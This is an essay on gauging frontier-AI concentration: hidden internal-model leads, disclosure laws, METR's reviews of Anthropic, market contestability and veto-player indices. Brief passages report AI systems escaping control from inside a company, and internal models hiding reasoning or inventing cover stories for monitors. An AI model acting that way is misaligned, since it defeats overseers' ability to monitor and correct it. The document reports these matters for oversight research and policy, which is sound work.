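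One company's decision can influence another's. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model until January. It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that OpenAI and Britain's prime minister followed. A wait of that length might work with only a few American companies, but a one-year pause would also need four Chinese ones. Neither would recall the open-weight models already in circulation. In an experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

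A falling count is therefore more worrying at some cut-offs than at others. If the number of developers within three months of the frontier falls from three to two, customers who need the best model lose an alternative, but a short pause becomes easier to arrange. If the number within twelve months falls from ten to five because the slowest developers drop out, customers who could manage with a year-old model lose half their suppliers, and a three-month pause becomes no easier. For those customers, a fall in the twelve-month count is the clearer warning, and the September figures suggest that this count is also less sensitive to measurement error than the six-month count.

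## Can outsiders see what the strongest AI systems can do?

Counts of frontier developers are based on models that outsiders can test. But a developer can use a model inside its own organisation before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This practice, called internal deployment, means public rankings can be out of date by an unknown amount. For example, Epoch AI lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no capability score.

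### How a gap can grow out of sight

Suppose the leading developer finishes a model in January, uses it in-house for six months and releases it in July. Its closest rival finishes and releases an equally good model in November. The release dates are four months apart, but the rival is ten months behind, because the leader had that capability in January. If the rival had instead finished its model in May and also kept it in-house for six months, the real lag would be four months. In general, the real lag is the public lag plus the leader's release delay minus the rival's.

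At the recent rate of progress, the leader's best model can handle tasks 1.9 times as long as the rival's can if the rival is four months behind, and five times as long if the rival is ten months behind.

A leader can also pull further ahead without any change in the public lag. In the table, the leader starts improving its models twice as fast as before but waits a little longer before each release. The follower keeps the old speed and releases its models immediately. All figures except the delay are in months of progress at the old speed.

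| | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's best internal model | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Leader's delay before release | none | 3 months | 6 months |
| Leader's best public model | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Follower's best model | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| Public gap | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Real gap | 4 | 10 | 16 |

For a year, the leader seems to improve at its usual pace while the follower keeps up. This appearance lasts only while the delay keeps growing. Once the delay settles at six months, the leader's public models also start improving at double speed and the public gap widens. By then, the leader has been moving faster for a year.

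### Signs of a hidden lead

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. Anthropic had noticed an improvement on many internal tasks, but a smaller one than Mythos had brought earlier in the year, so its hidden lead at that point was probably modest.

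By November the gap between unreleased and public models seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous and gave no measurements, so their accounts are better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

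Some of what these models have done is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. A proof that anyone can check is solid evidence of what a model can do, even if no outsider has used the model. But it shows only the minimum the model is capable of, and outsiders do not learn how often the model failed or what the attempts cost.

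At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. During the pause, rivals will appear to catch up with Anthropic's best public model, even if its unreleased models are pulling further ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He presumably knows what Anthropic has in-house, but he doesn't have the same knowledge of OpenAI's unreleased models.

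### What METR learned from Anthropic's private evidence

The evaluator METR has compared some of Anthropic's public statements with the evidence behind them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

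Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited capability is the main reassurance, it matters a great deal that outsiders cannot see how capable the next internal model is.

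Anthropic also disclosed more in private than in public about how much AI had sped up its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

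METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, to make its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR estimates that improvement is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The doubled speed in the table is therefore realistic, although METR did not find that Anthropic had lengthened its release delays to match.

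The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In both cases, the private evidence looked somewhat worse than the public account but did not overturn its main conclusion. Both cases come from a company that invited the evaluator in, so they are weak evidence about companies that have not.

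### The case against leaving internal use unwatched

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, argues that developers have strong reasons to use their best systems for AI research first, and that internal use gets much less scrutiny than a public release. The report describes two dangers. The first is that AI systems doing research might improve their successors faster than people could follow, and a system with its own aims could use its position inside the company to escape control. The second is that the systems might do what the company wants, and the company could gain so much economic and political power that governments could no longer check it, before anyone outside had noticed.

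Stix and colleagues propose setting rules on who may use an internal system and for what, testing for scheming, creating internal oversight bodies, and sharing selected information with governments. They point to other hazardous industries, where regulation begins before a product goes on sale.

Events since then support the first part of the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of its models than from customers' use. However, the feedback loop does not yet run by itself. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

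Keeping a model in-house also preserves some reversibility, because no hospital or tax office depends on it and the developer can switch it off without asking anyone. But almost no one outside the developer can then learn how the model behaves and act on what they learn. The results of internal use may also outlast the model, since switching it off would not undo a research lead it had created or remove the code it had written.

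### What developers have to disclose

The most direct rule is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The more detailed report on a model's capabilities and risks is due only when a developer makes the model available to others, so a developer can comply without publishing any test scores for its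 best internal model.

The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that are placed on the market. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. For the most capable models, companies that follow the accompanying code of practice send the Commission's AI Office a report on risks and safeguards. The report covers how they use the model, including to develop other models, but it is due around the time of release. The Act's preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Whether that exemption covers a model that writes the code for a commercial successor is debatable.

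The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline has passed, so there are no audits to judge yet. Hiring auditors does not by itself give the public any information about a model, so the accord's value as a source of indicators will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

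### Why developers keep things back

Some reasons for secrecy are good. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic's release pause is also meant to prevent misuse. Publishing details of a model's attacks could help criminals, and describing where a company stores its models or how it guards them could help thieves. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That protects Anthropic's commercial position, but it may also slow a race that many people want slowed.

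These reasons apply far more to methods than to results. A rival learns little about how to build a model from its ECI score and the date it first reached that score. Even a score alone could spur competitors by showing them what is possible, but a developer that announces its model's mathematical proofs has already accepted that risk. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that secrecy does not make the model safe.

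### Substitutes for testing the models

A developer could report how much compute it uses to run models for its own staff. A sharp rise would show that internal use was growing, and auditors could check the figure against electricity and chip records. Training compute alone would be a poor guide, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Compute used to run models might have been a better guide, since METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. But the figures may be difficult to get. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

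Staff can warn of things that no statistic covers, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are less useful. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools are far better now, but the trial is still a good reason not to measure research speed by asking researchers. METR's estimates from benchmark scores avoid that problem, though Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, which is too wide for a rule that takes effect at exactly two.

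Outside evaluators are the best substitute so far, and their access has improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that rival companies can take part in the same exercise. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access* (Akinai, 2026).

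Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and because the company can revoke any authority it grants. The last point is the most serious, because a developer that can switch off an indicator is most likely to do so when the results are bad. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Its published disagreements with Anthropic show that it can still be useful, but a legal right of access would make it much harder to shut out.

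Even with full access, evaluators may misjudge a model. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or invent cover stories for their monitors. The developer could then be wrong about its own model, and an evaluator who relied on the developer's tests would repeat the mistake.

Publishing dated results would require less trust and reveal few secrets. When a developer releases a model, it could publish the date it first used the model internally and the model's test scores from that time. Anyone could then calculate the real lag between internal use and public release. Epoch AI, for example, dates GPT-5.5 by its public release, even though Epoch tested a pre-release version. To prevent backdating, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the results on the day it obtained them and the results themselves later.

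At its current pace, METR's time horizon would more than triple during a six-month delay in publishing the results. A model such as Model 2, which Anthropic never planned to release, would not appear in them. The duty to report should therefore begin with internal use. Anthropic already expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and California receives summaries about internal use, normally every quarter. Adding each model's scores and the date of its first internal use to California's summaries would give at least one government a measure of the real gap within about three months.

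## Can newcomers still challenge the leading AI companies?

Regular reports on internal models would show how far ahead the leading developers are, but not whether a newcomer could catch up. A market is contestable if a rival can easily challenge and replace the leading companies. Customers with a bad supplier then don't have to wait for a regulator to act, because a rival can profit by offering them a better deal.

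### How a monopolist can lack power

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, presented a theory he developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig. In a perfectly contestable market, entry is free and exit costs nothing. Free entry means that a newcomer can produce as efficiently as the existing firms and customers think its product is just as good, even if entering is expensive. Costless exit means that a departing firm recovers everything it spent on entering, apart from ordinary wear and tear. Any cost it cannot recover is a sunk cost.

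Suppose one airline has a route to itself and overcharges. A rival can fly a plane in, undercut it, make a profit until the first airline cuts its fares, and then move the plane to another route. To prevent this, the first airline has to keep its fares low all along. Baumol shows that under these conditions even a monopolist earns no more than a normal return. A market can therefore be highly concentrated and still contestable. The route's HHI, a measure of concentration, is 1, the highest possible value, whether or not rivals are free to fly there.

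Sunk costs can stop the threat of new competitors from keeping prices down. Suppose a company must spend $10 billion to enter a market and expects to earn $2 billion above its running costs before the existing firms cut their prices. If it can then sell its equipment for $10 billion, entry is worth trying. If it can get back only $7 billion, it would lose $1 billion overall, so it stays out and prices stay high.

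Baumol treated perfect contestability as a benchmark that real markets rarely reach. *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development* (Baumol and Lee, 1991) reports that air travel was considerably less contestable than economists had thought when the United States deregulated it. The paper also describes a dispute over whether small departures from the benchmark do much harm, but this hardly matters for frontier AI, where the departures are large.

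### How frontier AI departs from the theory

Training a model is a sunk cost, because a developer whose model disappoints cannot resell the computing time. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, quotes a 2024 estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the figure would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. While chips are scarce, developers can recover money spent on data centres more easily than money spent on training, as xAI did by renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

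Long contracts make leaving expensive too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. Nearly all of that is for computing, and about half is due by the end of 2030. These contracts also reserve capacity that a newcomer might have wanted.

The theory assumes that newcomers can profit before existing firms react. But The Information reports that computing infrastructure can take years to finance and build, and that Nvidia's chief executive estimates one gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic release models every few weeks. Baumol and Lee point out that a newcomer can protect itself by signing up customers in advance, but few customers are likely to commit to a model that nobody has trained yet.

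A newcomer may also be unable to match the leaders' methods. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones. METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before makes this loop more plausible.

The market for access to open-weight models fits the theory surprisingly well. A company can download a model such as GLM-5.3, rent chips by the hour, undercut others selling access to models of that quality, and shut down when the profit disappears, with almost no sunk costs. However, it depends on another company to pay for training, and its product is months behind the frontier.

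### Measures of entry

| Measure | Available data | Possible sign of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover among leaders | Test scores, release dates, revenue | The same few companies keep swapping places |
| Cost and time of entry | Company accounts, founding dates, estimates of training costs | Costs grow faster than the market, or newcomers take longer to catch up |
| Price of a given capability | Price lists, test scores | Prices stop falling while costs keep falling |
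| Profit margins | Accounts of listed companies, press reports on others | Profits stay high after training costs, but nobody enters |
| Survival of newcomers | Funding rounds, new models, closures | Newcomers stop releasing competitive models |
| Ties to cloud and chip firms | Investment announcements, regulators' inquiries | More exclusive deals and fewer independent suppliers |
| Purchases of rivals | Merger filings, licensing deals, staff moves | Leaders absorb newcomers faster than new ones appear |

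Newcomers with enough money have caught up quickly. xAI started in March 2023 and had a top-three model 17 months later, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. Of the ten developers within twelve months of the frontier in September 2026, four date from 2023 or later: xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines, the youngest, took about a year and a half to get that close. The very top looks less open, since the only two developers within three months of the frontier were OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. It can also be hard to say whether a newcomer has survived, since xAI still trains models but is now part of SpaceX.

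Room for newcomers depends on costs relative to the size of the market. Baumol and Lee suggest estimating how many firms a market can support by dividing total demand by the output of a firm of the most efficient size. If a firm is most efficient at 10 million units a year and customers want 30 million, the market can support about three firms. Korinek and Vipra apply similar reasoning to AI. Rising development costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

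A rough calculation suggests that compute costs have grown slightly faster than the generative AI market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the market in 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute that year, so its compute bill was about a seventh of the market's revenue. By August 2026 the market was approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*. Anthropic's compute bill reached almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter, or about a fifth of the market's revenue.

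The comparison is crude, because the two market estimates come from different sources and Anthropic was a smaller player in 2023. Much of its bill also goes toward serving customers, an expense a newcomer without customers would not have. Training costs alone would be a better guide. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 training costs at $4.1 billion, against revenue of $4.5 billion. If training costs kept growing faster than the market, that would suggest there will be fewer developers in the future, even if none had closed yet.

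### Prices and profits

The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, gives the most encouraging figures. Quality-adjusted prices of language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. The number of developers rose from 9 to 47. The number offering the best available performance at some price point rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically kept its place among the best for only a few months.

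Prices can fall even if newcomers cannot compete at the frontier. Even a monopolist usually cuts its prices somewhat when its costs fall, and competition between companies that run old open-weight models can make those models cheaper without making it easier to train a new one. The OECD warns that companies active at several stages, from data centres to applications, can make the market harder to enter while prices fall. The total cost of a task can also rise, because AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do.

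Profits are also ambiguous. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) describes Anthropic as profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter of 2026. A headline linked from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 per cent of revenue. One would expect a result close to zero both in a contestable market and in a race whose winner hopes to raise prices later.

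Korinek and Vipra recall that in many digital platform markets, companies rushed in and lost money for years until most gave up, and the few survivors then earned monopoly profits. Low margins and many competitors can therefore come just before a market closes to newcomers. Profits that stayed high after subtracting training costs, yet attracted no newcomers, would be better evidence of entrenchment. Regular financial accounts would make it possible to check for this. Minimax and Z.ai published detailed figures when they sold shares in January 2026, and Anthropic's filings now offer similar information.

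### Dependence on cloud and chip companies

The FTC's staff used its legal powers to obtain confidential documents on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the cloud companies received shares, certain rights to revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' own cloud services. The agreements also left open the possibility that the cloud companies would one day buy the developers outright.

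The staff warned that the cloud companies might limit other developers' access to compute, that their partners might find it costly to leave, and that the cloud companies could use confidential information about those partners to build competing products. The report reflects confidential evidence only up to September 2024, and the staff say it is not a formal legal or economic analysis. It shows how rivals could gain leverage over the leading AI companies, but not that any rival has used it.

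Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. It found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control of it. A count of mergers would therefore leave out one of the most important relationships in the industry. In July 2025, the CMA also concluded that competition in British cloud services was not working well, and that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of customers' spending. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), from the German think tank cep, takes a similar view of the wider supply chain, arguing that compute is still the main bottleneck despite the spread of efficient open models.

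Companies can also absorb a rival without formally buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff and paid the company $650 million under a licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra describe similar arrangements between Amazon and Adept, and between Google and Character.ai. A useful count of acquisitions would include these deals. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts relationships between companies by type, such as capital, hardware, infrastructure or models. The same approach could show whether newcomers increasingly depend on their competitors.

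Such ties can help newcomers too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' growth.

However, most of the lending relied on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which profit from sales of the chips. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom partly guaranteed and 8.5 per cent on a smaller amount without a guarantee. On $24 billion, that difference would cost $660 million a year. Part of the difference arises because the lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last, so the guarantee alone is worth less than $660 million a year. The rate lenders charge a developer with no such backer would be a useful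 measure of how hard it is for newcomers to enter.

### A new leader in a closed market

The strongest evidence of rivalry is that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026 in revenue run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. You and Bye put Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and a reported $65 billion at the end of July, and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that Anthropic's had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. The order could change again, since Ehsan also reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

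Earlier fears of a lasting monopoly also proved premature. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra wrote that GPT-4 had a significant lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

Anthropic's success shows that being first did not guarantee OpenAI the largest revenue. It is weaker evidence that a company founded today could do the same, because Anthropic's compute cost $433 million in all of 2023 but nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI and Anthropic could trade the lead every quarter for five years, producing 20 changes of leader, without any newcomer joining them. A measure of turnover should count new companies among the leaders separately from changes in their order.

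OpenAI and Anthropic together earn just over half of the revenue in a market estimated at $200 billion. Trailing developers have much less money for their next models. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as the two US companies do. Cheap open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, but they also limit what their own developers earn. If those developers could no longer afford to train competitive models, their existing models would remain available but fall behind the leading ones.

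### Why these measures may change too late

Newcomers that reach the frontier today started some time ago. If entry had become impossible in April 2023, a month after xAI's founding, xAI could still have joined the top three in August 2024. To anyone watching the rankings, the market would have looked open to newcomers for more than a year after it had closed to them. Profit margins may change even later, because the surviving companies can raise prices only after enough of their rivals have given up.

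Counting newcomers' attempts to catch up with the leading AI companies would give an earlier warning than counting only their successes. Researchers could count an attempt once a new developer has secured enough chips and money for a competitive training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes a public database of leading companies' funding and compute spending, which could be extended to newcomers. If a newcomer needs about 18 months to catch up, researchers could detect a year without serious attempts about 18 months before the resulting year without successes.

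The OECD warns that regulators may hamper innovation if they act early and may allow concentration to become entrenched if they act late. A year with few newcomers could also be a false alarm, for example after a fall in the stock market. Regulators could first take steps that are easy to reverse, such as asking cloud companies how much capacity they have left for newcomers and on what terms they would offer it.

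## Can those in office still be blocked or voted out?

An office is contestable if a rival can realistically challenge and replace its holder. Elections provide that chance every few years, and between elections, legislatures, courts and coalition partners can block government action. Political scientists have measured electoral competition and these checks for decades, in far more countries than any dataset on AI covers. Most of their measures predate AI, though, and may miss cases where a legislature keeps its formal powers but can no longer keep up with the executive.

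### Why counting institutions is not enough

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary for a change of policy. Presidents, legislative chambers and the parties in a coalition government can all be veto players. Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player never makes change easier, though it sometimes makes no difference.

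Suppose two parties must agree on a budget between 0 and 10. The thrifty party wants 2, the generous party wants 8, and each prefers whichever figure is closer to its own. If the budget is now 0, the generous party will accept any increase, but the thrifty party will accept only figures below 4, so they can agree on anything between 0 and 4. Adding a third party that wants 5 doesn't change this range, because that party would also accept any increase. Adding one that wants 1 halves the range, because it would accept only figures below 2. If the budget is already 5, the original two parties can't agree on any change, so adding a third party makes no difference.

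When preferences lie on a single scale, a veto player whose position falls within the range of the others does not make policy harder to change. For the same reason, Tsebelis does not count a second chamber separately if the same parties control both. A president could therefore create a new chamber and an AI oversight council, fill both with allies, and face no more veto players than before.

### Henisz's index of political constraints

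In *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, Henisz (2000) turns this idea into a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 − D, where D is the average share of all possible policies that every veto player would prefer to the existing one. Henisz places the existing policy and each player's preferred policy at random on a line from 0 to 1, where on average they are evenly spaced. If the existing policy lies between two players' preferred policies, those players want to move it in opposite directions and nothing changes. If it lies at one end, all the players want to move it the same way, and they can agree on a range twice as wide as the distance from the existing policy to the nearest preferred one.

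| Independent veto points besides the executive | Average spacing | Chance that the existing policy is at one end | Range they can then agree on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | everything | 0 |
| One | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 |
| Two | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1 − 1/2 × 2/5 = 4/5 |

Henisz scores an unchecked executive at 0 because such an executive can always get exactly the policy they want. The first independent veto point adds 0.67, the second 0.13 and the third only 0.07. *Measures of Political Risk* (2016) describes the World Bank's rival count as rising in equal steps. Henisz's version seems closer to the truth, since losing the only check on a ruler matters more than losing one of five.

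The index also accounts for parties. F is the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties, which is roughly one minus the HHI of the parties' seat shares. With a single chamber, the score is 2/3 × F if the executive's party controls it and 2/3 × (1 − F) if the opposition does. The idea is that a large, united majority is easy for its own leader to manage and hard for an opposing leader to divide. In Guyana in 1990, the president's party held 42 of the 53 seats, so the score was 0.24 instead of the 0.67 it would have been without the adjustment for parties.

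This adjustment has little effect when two parties split the seats almost evenly, because F is then about one half and both formulas give about the same result. With the two-chamber formulas in Henisz (2015), *POLCON_2005 Codebook*, a legislature like the US Congress scores about 0.40 whether the president's party controls both chambers or neither.

Henisz compared his index with two ratings based on how governments behave, using political transitions in Peru, the Philippines, South Africa and South Korea. The index changed in the year of each transition, while the ratings changed up to five years later or not at all. However, the index can't give a timely warning unless somebody updates it, and the ESG Initiative at the Wharton School announced an update that runs only to the end of 2020.

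Courts are a weak point of Henisz's political constraints index. One version leaves them out for lack of data, while a wider version, described in QoG's *Political Constraints Index V*, adds the judiciary and regional governments. To decide which countries had independent courts, the original paper averaged a commercial rating of law and order over 1985–90 and applied the result to every year from 1960 to 1994. A government that packed its courts in 1975 could therefore have kept its full score for judicial independence.

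### Asking experts instead

Polity, a long-running dataset on political regimes, rates constraints on the executive from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the executive has unlimited authority, 3 means slight to moderate limits, 5 means substantial limits, and 7 means another body, such as a legislature, is at least as powerful as the executive. Even numbers mark cases in between. The scale is easy to understand but coarse. A country's legislature can lose a good deal of influence before the country's score drops from 7 to 6. The standard dataset also stops in 2018.

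V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts narrower questions. Its index of legislative constraints covers whether the legislature questions and investigates officials in practice, and whether opposition parties can take part in oversight. Its index of judicial constraints covers whether the government respects the constitution and obeys court rulings, and whether judges decide independently. Unlike Henisz's index, these indices can show when a parliament has the power to investigate but never uses it.

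The experts who code V-Dem's data often disagree. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) reports that five to ten experts usually code each observation, and that their answers typically have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 per cent of the scale, which is almost one point on a scale from 0 to 4. A simple average of five such experts would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, and an average of ten about 0.6.

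V-Dem's method of combining expert ratings is better than a simple average. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that its statistical model corrects for experts who are habitually strict or lenient and gives less weight to those who often contradict their colleagues. The model also produces an uncertainty interval for each score, which widens when experts disagree, and carries this uncertainty into the overall indices. But if every expert on a country becomes stricter at the same time, the model probably can't distinguish this from a real decline.

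Alarm thresholds should be based on these intervals. V-Dem's annual report counts an indicator as declining only if it has fallen by at least half a point since the country's decline began and the intervals for the two scores do not overlap. This rule prevents many false alarms but can delay a real one. V-Dem recalculates the scores for all past years in every edition, so thresholds should be applied to scores from the same edition.

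### What V-Dem found for 2025

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies, home to 74 per cent of the world's population, and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Democracy was declining in 44 countries and improving in 18. The average country was about as democratic as in 1995, but the level of democracy for the average person had fallen back to that of 1978 because several very populous countries have declined. The country average was 10 per cent below its 2012 peak, a fall that has been statistically significant since 2020, and the population-weighted average was 30 per cent below its 2003 peak.

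The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, lost V-Dem's classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for legislative constraints fell by a third in one year, to the lowest level in more than a century, while its electoral scores stayed stable. V-Dem's experts thought that Americans could still vote their leaders out but that Congress was doing much less to restrain the president. Henisz's index would have shown almost no change, because both parties still held close to half the seats in each chamber.

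V-Dem's report came out in March 2026, so an event from January 2025 took about 14 months to appear in it. The November 2026 midterms will appear in the next edition. This schedule may be fast enough to track an erosion of checks over a decade, but if a third of the usual legislative restraint disappeared within a year, V-Dem could record the loss only after it had happened.

Nord and colleagues list ten countries, including Brazil and Poland, where democracy is recovering from a recent decline. Voters had removed the incumbents in Brazil in 2022 and in Poland in 2023. Re: Russia, an analysis site, concludes from the report that reversal remains possible as long as the damage has not reached the electoral system. On that view, a fall in the electoral scores should cause more alarm than an equal fall in the legislative ones. But the legislative scores may give earlier warning, since a government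 that has escaped oversight could use its freedom to interfere with the next election.

### When vetoes protect a mistake

Adding veto players makes it harder for a government to do harm, but also harder to undo harm already done. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* sums up the standard view in political science that, other things equal, countries with more veto players are better at committing to policies but worse at adapting them. Henisz concedes that checks can cause the "lock-in" of bad policies, and gives German labour-market reform and Brazilian fiscal reform as examples. He assumes that constraints do more good than harm on average. That may be right for investors worried about expropriation, but they want policy to be stable rather than easy to reverse.

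A high count can therefore be a bad sign for reversibility. Suppose a government with one independent legislative chamber scores 2/3 on Henisz's index. It moves its tax system onto a model from a single AI company, under a contract that lets the company refuse any major change. The company then meets Tsebelis's definition of a veto player. If Henisz's index counted it, the score for tax policy would rise to 4/5, the same as if the country had added a second independent legislative chamber.

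It helps to count vetoes on seizing power separately from vetoes on correcting mistakes. A court that can stop a president from postponing an election preserves voters' chance to change course, while a supplier that can stop a ministry from cancelling a failed AI system removes a chance to do so. Reversibility shrinks if the court loses its veto or the supplier gains one, but a simple count of veto players falls in the first case and rises in the second.

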